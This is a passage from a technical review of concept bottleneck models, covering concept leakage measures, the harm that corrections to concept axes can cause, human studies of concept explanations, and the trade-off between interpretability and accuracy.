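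Mahinpei and colleagues then used meaningless concepts, each recording which side of a randomly placed boundary an image fell on. With 100 of them, a head that received the continuous scores was right 92% of the time, and one that received the true 0 or 1 values was right 78% of the time. The 78% shows that high accuracy is poor evidence that a model's concepts are relevant or even meaningful, though it isn't leakage under the definitions above, because the true values themselves carry the information. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) generalizes this result. If a linear classifier can separate the classes using d numbers per image, a number of random concepts proportional to d will usually preserve the separation.

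In a last experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether adding an unnamed unit would keep the named ones clean. The correct output was "yes" when at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had labels for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two reached 75% accuracy, while jointly trained models exceeded 90% when λ was small. Adding an unlabelled unit for the third concept didn't solve the problem. In some runs the unit failed to learn the concept, and the named units still carried information about it because nothing in training kept it out.

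### A bottleneck that doesn't limit information

Almudévar and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. Koh's design requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't limit what else the unit encodes. A unit could even encode the entire image and still meet the requirement. The layer has few units, but a single real number can hold a great deal of information.

Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty on

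I(Ĉᵢ; X | Cᵢ)

which is the information the axis carries about the input beyond the true value of its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to giving the unit a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and penalising its squared distance from the target. On the robot, the readings for a calm bystander and an upset one would have the same target whenever there was no danger. Training also adds random noise to each unit. The noise matters because it hides small gaps, such as the one between 0.10 and 0.15, that a sharp decision head could otherwise exploit.

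Almudévar and colleagues tested the penalty on two collections of simple images, MPI3D and Shapes3D. The task was to identify an object's shape. They withheld the labels for some properties that the task depended on, then measured how much of the uncertainty about those properties the model's representation removed beyond what the named concepts explained.

| Model | Leakage, MPI3D | Accuracy, MPI3D | Leakage, Shapes3D | Accuracy, Shapes3D |
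|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.1% | 100% |
| Mild penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 32.2% |
| Strict penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% |

Every model in the table predicted the named concepts perfectly, so a test of concept accuracy could not have distinguished them. Most of the ordinary models' task accuracy came from leakage. With the mild penalty, a 2.5% leak on Shapes3D was enough to get every answer right, so even a small leak can have a large effect on task accuracy.

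The remedy was less effective on photographs. With the strict penalty, leakage fell from 3.8% to 2.4% on photographs of birds and only from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals. Task accuracy fell by three or four points on both. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is still hard to remove completely when images vary a lot.

They argue that the loss of accuracy "should not be viewed negatively", because it shows that the model relies less on unnamed information. That is fair if accuracy is being used to test the list of named concepts. On the simple images, two other designs that pass only 0 or 1 values to the head were almost as accurate as the model with the strict penalty, which suggests that the named concepts can't support much higher accuracy. The loss is still a drawback for someone who needs the model's predictions.

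### Comparing the measures

The simplest measure is surplus accuracy. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

One experiment used pictures of clothing with eight named categories. One category, "tops", covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so it can't distinguish between them. The true categories alone allow at most 60% accuracy, but an ordinary bottleneck model reached 91%. When the researchers replaced the model's category estimates with the true values, its accuracy dropped to 60%.

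Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead measure how much the readings add about the answer for someone who already knows all the true concepts:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

To estimate leakage, they train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's readings, then take the difference between their log losses. Parisini and colleagues score each axis separately, as in the definitions of task and inter-concept leakage, by how much more information it carries than its true concept.

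The measures can give conflicting results even for the robot. Both columns of the table below use the same danger axis, alone in the first column and alongside an accurate axis for upset bystanders in the second.

| Measure | Only danger has an axis | Both have axes |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus accuracy | 25 points | 0 |
| Added by the readings once all true concepts are known | 0.5 bit | 0 |
| Excess information in the danger axis about the right action | 0.5 bit | 0.5 bit |
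| Excess information in the danger axis about the bystander | no second concept to compare | 0.5 bit |

Surplus accuracy is always zero when the list is complete, because no model can beat perfect accuracy. Errors in reading the concepts can also hide a leak. The joint x-ray model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, compared with 0.16 for its oracle. It therefore showed no surplus, although the one-concept versions of the same design leaked heavily.

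The estimate from Makonnen and colleagues depends on the choice of classifier and was occasionally negative on their smaller problems, although a true amount of information cannot be negative. Their main tests used artificial data with a known amount of leakage, and the estimates generally fell as the leakage did. The scores from Parisini and colleagues have the most practical support, since they predicted models' responses to corrections better than earlier measures did.

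A low score on any of these measures of the readings does not guarantee that the decision depends on the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated Parisini's task score for several designs. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, and an energy-based model, which rates how well concepts and answers fit together, scored 0.002. The energy-based model scored low because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. Almudévar and colleagues found that, on Shapes3D, the internal representation of the same kind of model contained about as much withheld information as that of an unrestricted network.

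### Cures and what they remove

Rounding each reading to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head removes the difference between the robot's 0.10 and 0.40. A rounded axis could still leak if joint training led the encoder to signal danger whenever the bystander was upset. The robot would then always act correctly, but its danger axis would be wrong in one of four situations. Comparing the axis with the danger labels would reveal the error.

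Independent training instead gives the head only true labels of 0 and 1, so the head never learns what a score of 0.40 implies. The encoder's scores may still contain extra information, as they did for the handwritten digits, but the head has not learned to use it. Parisini and colleagues combine independent training with 0 or 1 values, and say that this makes leakage impossible by definition.

Kalampalikis and colleagues restrict which concepts may influence which answers. In their clothing model, only "tops" can affect the score for "T-shirt". This cut the surplus from about 31 points to zero, but accuracy fell to 57%. Restricting only the links among the concepts left a surplus of 30 points, or about 8 if the categories also had to be mutually exclusive. The method would not help the robot, because the leak passes through the link between danger and stopping, and that link is legitimate.

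*Concept Flow Models* divides the decision into a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. A tree with m branching points would need about m times as many random concepts to preserve the separation between classes, so meaningless axes are less likely to support a correct answer.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that an information penalty reduced leakage and improved accuracy on three image collections. These results seem to contradict those of Almudévar and colleagues, but the penalties differ. This one discourages information about the input while preserving information about the answer. The robot's answer depends on the bystander's mood, so the penalty would do little to remove that leak. It may work well when most of the surplus information is irrelevant to the task.

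*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises task leakage directly and reports a 30% reduction. Leakage between concepts also fell, although the penalty did not target it. Early in training, readings for the concept "athletic performance" differed sharply between three classes of input, but later the three distributions nearly merged.

A complete cure would return the robot to its 75% ceiling, unless its designers gave it another way to detect upset bystanders.

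### The case for controlled leakage

Because of this drawback, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. In both, he assumes that each concept's representation has a part C̄ᵢ, which an intervention overwrites, and a residual part Rᵢ, which it leaves unchanged.

The first condition, sufficiency, is the one given earlier for a residual channel: together, the residual parts must supply what the answer requires beyond the named concepts. The second, localisation, is

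I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

where −i means every concept except i. It requires the overwritable part to add about as much information about the answer as the true concept would.

The robot's single danger reading can't satisfy both sufficiency and localisation, because resetting it also erases the bystander's mood. A design with one number for danger and a second, unnamed number for the bystander satisfies sufficiency exactly. It satisfies localisation only roughly, even though it separates the two perfectly. The left side of the localisation condition is 0.5 bit and the right side is 0.31 bit, because danger is more informative when the bystander's mood is already known.

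To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective: the error on the answer after every named concept has been set to its true value. If C is the set of true concepts and R the residual information, the lowest this error can go is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training can't change H(Y | C), which depends only on the task and the list. It can lower the error further only by increasing I(Y; R | C), the information the residual adds. The proof assumes that overwriting the concepts leaves the residual intact and that the head is flexible enough.

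The new term doesn't require localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it arises anyway because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from where its true value appears is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. To support this, he trained a network without a penalty for concept errors, setting 22 of its internal units to the true concept values when calculating the new term. When the trained network ran without being given those values, the units predicted the matching concepts fairly well. Verghese and colleagues later proved that the two conditions don't prevent harmful corrections.

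His main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 attributes. The leaky model has 500 unnamed activations in addition to the 22 named ones and is trained with the new term. The non-leaky model has no unnamed activations, and its two parts are trained independently.

| | Leaky model | Non-leaky model |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept score | 93.7% | 93.9% |

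The concept score is the chance that the model gives a higher reading to a random bird with the attribute than to a random bird without it. The leaky model identified far more birds and detected the named attributes almost as well.

### Is the leaky model just as interpretable?

Espinosa Zarlenga says that critics haven't specified a sense of interpretability in which the leaky model does worse. The nearly equal concept scores don't help show whether it is less interpretable, since leakage can leave them unchanged, as with the robot's danger axis, which would score 100%.

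His comparison of the decision heads is more informative. Each head computes a species' score as a weighted sum of activations. He listed the five largest weights for each species in both models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, compared with 4.45 for two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting values. Without the new training term, the overlap was only 2.01. The term clearly leads the head to give large weights to the named attributes, and mostly to the same ones as in the non-leaky model.

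The top five weights still leave out most of what determines the score. Suppose five attributes each have a weight of 2 and an activation of 1, so together they contribute 10. If 500 unnamed activations also equal 1 and each has a weight of 0.05, they contribute 25, though none has a weight near the top five. The unnamed activations also have no fixed range, so a small weight may multiply a large number. Since both models read the attributes about equally well, most of the 26-point difference in accuracy probably comes from the unnamed activations.

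The leaky model is also less interpretable in one testable sense. Parisini and colleagues call a model interpretable if people can trace its output to the values of its named concepts. The test is how well someone who sees only those values can predict what the model will do. A robot that decides from a clean danger axis alone is perfectly predictable, even when it wrongly drives past an upset bystander. Once it has an unnamed channel for the bystander, it makes no mistakes, but an observer who sees "no danger" can't tell whether it will stop.

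An incomplete list can't explain why an answer is correct, but it can completely explain why a non-leaky model gave that answer. Espinosa Zarlenga defends partial explanations by arguing that a non-leaky model's decisions are no better explained, but this confuses the two kinds of explanation. For an operator trying to work out why a robot made a mistake, the useful explanation is why the model gave its answer.

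The experiment also doesn't directly test premise 3. Espinosa Zarlenga counts information in the 500 unnamed activations as leakage, but a named axis can carry only the information its name describes while other information reaches the decision through the unnamed activations. To test the premise, he would have to measure leakage in the 22 named activations alone. Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with the extra unit gives some reason to doubt that the named activations are free of leakage, though their model did not have the new training term.

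To check how much a separate, unnamed channel contributes, Kalampalikis and colleagues estimate its predictive power and that of the named concepts, then report the concepts' share of the total. Randomly switching the channel off during training increases that share. In the clothing model, the channel then varied most for items such as T-shirts and shirts, which the categories can't distinguish, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which they can. An unnamed channel can therefore mostly supply what the named concepts miss without taking over the whole decision.

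As future work, Almudévar and colleagues propose combining such a channel with their penalty, so that training keeps unrelated information out of the named axes and puts whatever else the task requires in one unnamed variable. If this worked, the robot could still stop for upset bystanders even though its danger axis tracked only danger.

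## Whether people can understand and correct an agent through its axes

Premise 4 is that people can understand and control an agent by reading or setting an axis. This involves three abilities: reading the axis accurately, using it to predict what the agent will do, and overwriting the axis to change what the agent does. People can have one of these abilities without the others.

For example, the robot with the leaky danger axis stops whenever the axis reads above 0.25. A screen that shows "danger" for readings above 0.5 is always right about danger, but an operator who uses it to predict whether the robot will stop will be wrong in one situation out of four, when only the bystander is upset.

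### From 100% to 75%

Now suppose a careful operator replaces every danger reading with its true value, 0 or 1.

| Situation | Reading | Action before | Corrected reading | Action after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All calm | 0.10 | continue (right) | 0 | continue (right) |
| Only the bystander is upset | 0.40 | stop (right) | 0 | continue (wrong) |
| Danger, bystander calm | 0.90 | stop (right) | 1 | stop (right) |
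| Danger, bystander upset | 0.90 | stop (right) | 1 | stop (right) |

Every correction moves the axis reading closer to its true value, yet accuracy falls from 100% to 75% because the corrections erase the robot's only information about the upset bystander. An operator who corrected only readings on the wrong side of 0.5 would have changed nothing, leaving accuracy at 100%. The drop therefore depends on how people make corrections as well as on the leak.

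Verghese and colleagues define intervention harm as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the model's average loss after someone sets the axes in the set S to their true values, and R_∅ is its average loss with no corrections. Any unnamed channel keeps its old value. A correction is harmful if η(S) is above zero. If the loss is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one, the robot's intervention harm is 0.25.

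### How a true correction can do unlimited damage

The designers could try to protect the bystander's information by putting it in a separate channel. Espinosa Zarlenga's sufficiency and localisation conditions were meant to describe when such a design is safe. Verghese and colleagues prove that corrections can do unlimited damage even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency fails by an arbitrarily small amount.

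Their proof constructs a model that encodes the missing information awkwardly. Suppose a robot must estimate the cost of moving on. Danger adds 1 to the cost and an upset bystander adds 100. Each occurs half the time, independently, and the danger axis is wrong 1% of the time. The unnamed channel records only whether the danger reading and the bystander's mood match, with 0 if they do (danger and upset, or neither) and 1 if they differ. The decision head can work out the mood perfectly by combining this channel with the danger reading. It errs only when the danger reading is wrong, so 1% of its estimates are off by 1, and the average squared error is 0.01.

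When an operator corrects a wrong danger reading, the channel stays the same. The head still combines the two, but now it gets the wrong mood. The estimate was off by 1 and is now off by 100, so the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 100. In general, if the axis is wrong with probability p and the unlisted factor adds b to the answer, the harm is

(b² − 1)p

Localisation holds exactly here because both sides of its condition equal one bit. Sufficiency falls short by −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0.08 bits when p is 1%. Reducing p can make this shortfall arbitrarily small, and increasing b can then make the harm arbitrarily large.

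The harm can grow without limit only because the penalty for a mistake can. If we only count right and wrong estimates, the correction makes no difference, since the same 1% are wrong before and after. The theorem shows that a designer can't rule out harm by checking how much information each part of the model holds, because harm also depends on how the head combines the parts. It doesn't show that trained models use the kind of encoding it describes.

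### Correcting some axes but not others

An operator rarely has time to check every axis, and correcting only some of them can also do harm. Suppose a robot sets its speed from the sum of two readings, one for crowding and one for how slippery the floor is. If the first is 0.3 too high and the second is 0.3 too low, the errors cancel and the speed is right. Correcting either reading alone makes the speed wrong until the other is corrected too. Verghese and colleagues call harm from correcting some of the axes "partial harm" and harm from correcting all of them "endpoint harm".

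*TRACE* (2026) describes a model that assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment. Its performance rose sharply over about five corrections when the researchers corrected the most influential concepts first, but fell below the uncorrected level after more than two corrections when they chose concepts in random order. Some of the concepts are calculated from others, such as a percentage change from two measurements, so a partial correction can leave the model with inconsistent values. For a model that diagnoses acute respiratory distress syndrome, *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that correcting related concepts together fixed more errors than correcting them independently.

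Espinosa Zarlenga's training term lowers the error after every concept has been set to its true value, but it ignores the states in between. Verghese and colleagues add a penalty for each harmful step:

average of max(0, loss after correcting one more axis − loss before)

The training procedure samples random sets of corrected axes and random next corrections. The penalty cannot alter the concept readings, so the model can reduce it only by changing the unnamed channel or the head.

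The first test used artificial data with five labelled concepts and two to 15 unlabelled ones. Without Espinosa Zarlenga's term or the penalty, 84% of the possible correction orders passed through a harmful state. Espinosa Zarlenga's term removed the endpoint harm on average but left partial harm, and adding the penalty cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. Endpoint harm and the number of harmful orders both rose as the answer depended more on unlabelled concepts.

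On the bird photographs, they chose 80 different sets of 50 attributes and trained three models with 32 unnamed variables on each set. They then corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. Espinosa Zarlenga's term reduced the average endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so correcting every attribute helped slightly, but 91.2% of the orders still included a harmful state. Adding the penalty lowered that share to 51.4% and the largest partial harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy hardly changed, at 77.9% with neither term, 78.2% with Espinosa Zarlenga's term alone and 78.1% with both.

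The 91.2% sounds worse than it is, because Verghese and colleagues count any rise in loss above a hundred-millionth as harmful.

### Less harm can mean less help

A robot that ignored its danger axis would have no intervention harm at all, because corrections would never change what it did. It would also give the operator no control. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, therefore separate the harm corrections do from the good they do:

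loss after correction = loss before + harm − useful gain

Here harm is the average increase in loss from corrections that make a prediction worse, and useful gain is the average decrease from those that make it better.

They repeated the bird experiment with 80 new sets of attributes. In all 80, the penalty again reduced partial harm, but it also raised the loss before correction, during partial correction and after full correction. After they adjusted the models' confidence, the uncorrected loss was 0.0049 higher with the penalty, while the largest partial harm was only 0.0039 lower. Harm is measured relative to the uncorrected prediction, so making that prediction worse can reduce the measured harm.

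The penalty also weakened the models' response to corrections. When Lai and colleagues held the uncorrected predictions fixed, the penalised models kept only 8.5% of the harm from single corrections and 9.3% of the useful gain. Multiplying each correction's effect by a small number, typically 0.13, had much the same result without the penalty. This scaling matched the penalised models' largest partial harm and had a lower loss throughout. The penalty's one advantage was that fewer correction orders included a harmful state, 45% compared with 61% under scaling.

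A similar trade-off appeared in models that judge breast ultrasound images from features such as a lump's shape and margin. Training on the worst possible set of corrections, rather than the average one, reduced harm in all 21 comparisons but reduced useful gain by more. On one collection of images, harm fell by 0.039 and useful gain by 0.073. The comparisons overlap in data and models, and the models identified the features poorly. A separate test on 146 reserved cases had results in the same direction but was inconclusive.

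If people can control an agent by setting an axis, they can also do damage by setting it wrongly. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that when less information bypassed the named concepts, true corrections helped more and false ones hurt more. Whether it is worth making an agent responsive to corrections therefore depends on how often the operator is right, which simulations that insert true values can't measure.

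### Describing an agent and predicting it

Studies of reward components test whether people understand an agent when they can only read its axes. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people with no training in AI to watch an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. One group saw bars showing how much future reward of each type the agent expected from each attack, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or losses for damaging a friendly one. A second group saw maps of which parts of the scene affected those estimates. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

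At the end, the participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who saw both displays gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither, and those who saw the reward bars did better than those who didn't. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected heavy losses from hitting friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy. The researchers traced these false expectations to training, when the agent had sometimes attacked friends at random.

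No group got better at predicting the agent's next attack over the 14 decisions, and which group did best varied from one decision to the next. On three decisions, people who saw both displays predicted worst and people who saw neither predicted best. Some of those with both displays tried to take everything into account, while a participant with neither guessed correctly that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. Participants made each prediction before seeing the explanation for that turn, so the test measured what they had learned from earlier turns, not how well they could have predicted with the current bars in front of them.

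Reward bars seem better suited to showing an agent's priorities. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which people had to work out the priorities of agents that drove on a motorway or played Pacman. One driving agent, for example, got the most reward for keeping to the right-hand lane, and another for speeding up. The bars helped people identify these priorities more than a selection of the agent's most important moments did. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), people did best when they saw both the bars and what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. With common situations, people who saw only one of these displays sometimes did no better than guessing.

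Knowing an agent's priorities may still not help people decide what to do with it. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested a different kind of explanation, which showed people altered game images that would have led the agent to choose another action. These images improved people's understanding of agents' strategies but didn't help them choose the right agent for a task. Participants also disliked the explanations that had helped them. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), by contrast, users were satisfied with placebo explanations, and satisfaction was only weakly related to test scores. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) ask researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation, not just how confident they feel.

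### How many concepts people can handle

A longer list of axes is more likely to be complete but harder to use. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 people recruited online to mark which concepts were present in photographs of scenes, then guess which of four labels a model had given each photograph. One group worked from example images instead of concepts.

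| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's label predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | not asked | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

When shown more concepts, participants took longer and recognised them less accurately, and their predictions did not improve. Concepts had little advantage over ten example images, even though the researchers used only photographs for which identifying every concept correctly would have given the model's label. When participants could choose lists of 4 to 64 concepts, knowing that longer lists explained more of the model's decisions, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, fewer than the 112 in the standard bird model.

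### People who can change the concepts

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let people overwrite a model's concept values while working with it. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each judged ten images of skin lesions. They changed concept values 93 times, and only 14 of these changes altered the model's diagnosis. The changes mostly made the concept values more accurate, but the diagnoses did not generally improve.

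In the same study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. When players changed concepts, their agreement with the model rose from 76.7% for its first suggestion to 83.3% for its last. Furby and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of trust, but players can also raise it by moving the sliders until the model recommends what they already wanted to do. Players who made changes were not significantly more accurate. Players were more accurate when they saw the concepts than when they saw only the model's suggestion, although the evidence for this was fairly weak.

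*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. It analyses results from 705 people who each classified either ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or ten birds as one of two kinds of sparrow. The model used six concepts and classified eight of the ten items correctly.

| Help from the model | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
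|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts people could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, with no significant difference between them overall. When the model was wrong, however, people who could see its concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. For sparrows, people did significantly better with either version that included concepts than with no help. The answer alone did not significantly improve accuracy, but neither version with concepts was significantly better than the answer alone.

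About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, just significantly above the 79% for the answer alone. The people who used the feature may have been more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because excluding people who never changed a concept made no difference for emails. They suggest that changing concepts helps when the task is hard but the concepts are easy to see. For example, it is easier to check whether a bird has a striped chest than whether an email conveys "time pressure".

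People's confidence and trust only partly followed their performance. Those who could change the sparrow concepts were both more confident and more accurate than those with no help. Overall trust in the model did not differ between the versions, but in both tasks, people who actually changed concepts were less inclined than those who saw only answers to think the model would beat a novice. Since the model was wrong one time in five, some loss of trust may have been reasonable.

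The experiment provides little evidence about leaky axes, because Bogani and colleagues trained the two parts of their model independently, which keeps the head from learning to use leaked information. It also involved single classifications, which people could make at their own pace. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would give people no time to check even six concepts for each one. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that researchers rarely test concept bottlenecks with people, and calls for such studies in reinforcement learning, where agents are designed mainly to act without human involvement.

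### Where corrections help

Simulated corrections often improve decisions, but both examples here assume that the person making them knows where the mistakes are. In cancer imaging, *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaced only the concept readings that were on the wrong side of the threshold. The chance of ranking a random cancer above a random benign case rose by 1.1 percentage points for masses, 3.4 for calcifications and 13.9 for lung nodules. *NeRD* (2026) describes a model that writes out its reasoning about skin lesions. Correcting an average of 2.26 statements per case in 73 cases raised overall accuracy from 80.8% to 85.8%. The researchers intervened only where the diagnosis was already wrong, so accuracy could not have fallen.

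Corrections can also help agents. *LICORICE* (2024) found that an agent with noisy concept readings earned more reward as researchers corrected more of them, and that changing only whether a door was open changed what the agent did. The choice of axes matters too. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* tested corrections on deliberately weakened agents. Agents using its selection method earned 40% more reward than those using the best alternative in pole balancing and 87% more in a grid world, but only 4% more in Pong and 0.5% more in a boxing game.

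Named axes may be most useful to a designer, who can spend hours examining a decision that the agent made in an instant. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose concepts describe objects and the relations between them. By inspecting these concepts, the researchers found and fixed a previously unknown case of misalignment in Pong. A score alone would probably not have revealed this fault or the false expectations in the strategy game.

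People also need shared words to instruct an agent. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) argues that AI systems should be able to explain themselves and take advice in terms that people understand, whatever representations they use internally. Engineers can also attach such terms after training, for example by steering emotion vectors inside a language model. Whether the terms are built in or added later, they have to cover what people need to say. For example, if a robot's operator can set only a danger axis and sees that a bystander is upset, she has to report a danger that isn't there to make the robot stop.

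## What named axes cost in performance

Premise 5 is that the cost in performance is acceptable. An agent that decides through named axes can use only what those axes contain, so it may choose worse than an agent that is free to use everything its sensors provide. A task has a trade-off between interpretability and performance if the best model people can interpret does worse than the best model of any kind. For named axes, the cost is

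best performance of any model − best performance of a model that decides from the named axes alone

In principle, restricting a network to named axes can't improve its best possible performance, because an unrestricted network could learn to compute the same axes and decide from them. In practice, researchers can compare only the models they have trained. When data are scarce, the restriction can rule out solutions that fit the training examples but fail on new ones, so the restricted model sometimes performs better.

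The robot that must stop for danger or for an upset bystander is right at most 75% of the time if it has only a danger axis, however long it trains. Adding an axis for upset bystanders removes that limit, but the robot can still misread either axis. If it reads each one correctly 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it acts correctly about 95% of the time. More training data could reduce the misreadings, but only the bystander axis can recover the missing 25 points. A decision head too simple to combine the axes properly would reduce accuracy further.

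### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two models differ in many ways besides their axes, and any of these differences can create or hide a cost.

When a concept bottleneck model is compared with an ordinary network, the difference in training data is the easiest to overlook. The bottleneck model learns from concept labels as well as answers, while the ordinary network usually learns from answers alone. A fairer comparison would use a network that also learns to predict the same concept labels but doesn't have to base its answers on those predictions.

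A fair comparison matches compute and model size, because larger networks with more training usually do better whether or not they have named axes. Comparing a small bottleneck model with a large unrestricted one would make the axes appear to hurt performance more than they do. For agents, compute also includes the time they have to choose an action, since a cruder but faster evaluation lets them look further ahead.

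The comparison should also check that the axes still measure what they are named for. The experiments on leakage showed that a bottleneck model can match an ordinary network's accuracy by encoding unnamed information in its named units. When that happens, the model's accuracy is weak evidence of how much performance is lost by using named axes.

### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that people often assume without proof that interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin criticised charts that show accuracy falling as interpretability rises but aren't based on real data. Rudin wrote that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on carefully prepared tables with meaningful columns, such as age and number of previous arrests.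 In one example, using records from Florida, a few if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again.

Rudin also gave a theoretical reason to expect such results. A limited amount of data rarely singles out one best model, and if many varied models predict almost equally well, at least one of them is probably simple enough to understand. Interpretable models can also improve a project indirectly, because an analyst who sees how a model reaches its answers may notice and fix errors in the data.

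The argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims a trade-off exists, but it doesn't show that a particular list of axes loses no performance on a particular task. There may be many good models and still none that uses only the designers' axes. The robot can be right more than 75% of the time only if its model responds in some way to the bystander's mood, so no model limited to danger is among the good ones.

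Rudin's best examples also start from tables whose columns somebody has already named, whereas a camera image is a grid of pixels. For images, Rudin pointed to networks that compare parts of a picture with prototypes, which are typical image parts learned during training. People can look at the prototypes, but nobody chose them beforehand. A model can therefore be interpretable without predefined axes, so evidence that interpretability sacrifices little performance only partly supports premise 5.

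### X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues' original experiments compared bottleneck models with an ordinary network of the same kind. On the knee x-rays, the bottleneck models were no less accurate. Their typical error in the predicted grade was between 0.42 and 0.44, depending on the training method, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary network.

The birds were harder.

| Model | Species identified correctly |
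|---|---|
| Ordinary network that also predicts the attributes on the side | 83.8% |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% |
| Bottleneck, trained jointly | 80.1% |
| Bottleneck, trained independently | 76.0% |

The independently trained bottleneck scored nearly eight points lower than the network that had the same attribute labels. Sequential training, which lets the head adapt to the encoder's mistakes, did no better on this task. The difference usually reported is about two points, which comes from comparing joint training with the ordinary network. But joint training is the method most prone to leakage, and the ordinary network never saw the attribute labels.

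The list of attributes was also unusually good. Koh and colleagues used majority vote to give every bird of a species the same labels, so the true labels nearly determine the species. Most of the lost performance must therefore come from misread attributes. The gap is much larger with shorter lists, such as 73.3% versus 47.6% on 22 bird attributes.

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) tried to remove the cost by giving each concept more room. The model learns two vectors for each concept, c⁺ for when it is present and c⁻ for when it is absent. If p is the estimated probability that the concept is present, the head receives

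p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

The network computes both vectors for each input, so they can describe more than whether the concept is present. To correct the concept, a person sets p to 0 or 1, and the head then receives only the matching vector. The researchers reported accuracy as good as or better than that of ordinary networks, even with few concept labels. They also reported larger gains from corrections than in earlier bottleneck models.

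The extra room also makes the design weaker evidence for premise 5. With 112 concepts and vectors of 16 numbers, the head would receive 1,792 numbers, but people can read only the 112 probabilities. Two images with the same probabilities can still lead to different answers. The method shows that a model can report named concepts with little loss of accuracy, but not that it can decide from those concepts alone.

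### Accurate answers from wrong concepts

*Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) examines whether models keep their accuracy by using their concepts wrongly. It uses the bird photographs with all 312 attributes, labelled separately for each image. For each photograph, a model switches on a subset of the attributes and predicts the species from that subset's scores.

Some models got their scores from a predictor trained on the human attribute labels. Others used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and scored each attribute by how well its name matched the photograph. Panousis and Marcos combined each source of scores with several methods for training the switches. The table shows two of those methods, both with the larger of two image encoders.

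| Source of scores | Switching method | Species correct | Switched-on attributes really present | Attributes switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ℓ₀ | 83.2% | 15.3% | about 51 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 18.2% | about 14 |
| Trained predictor | ℓ₀ | 80.0% | 33.9% | about 49 |
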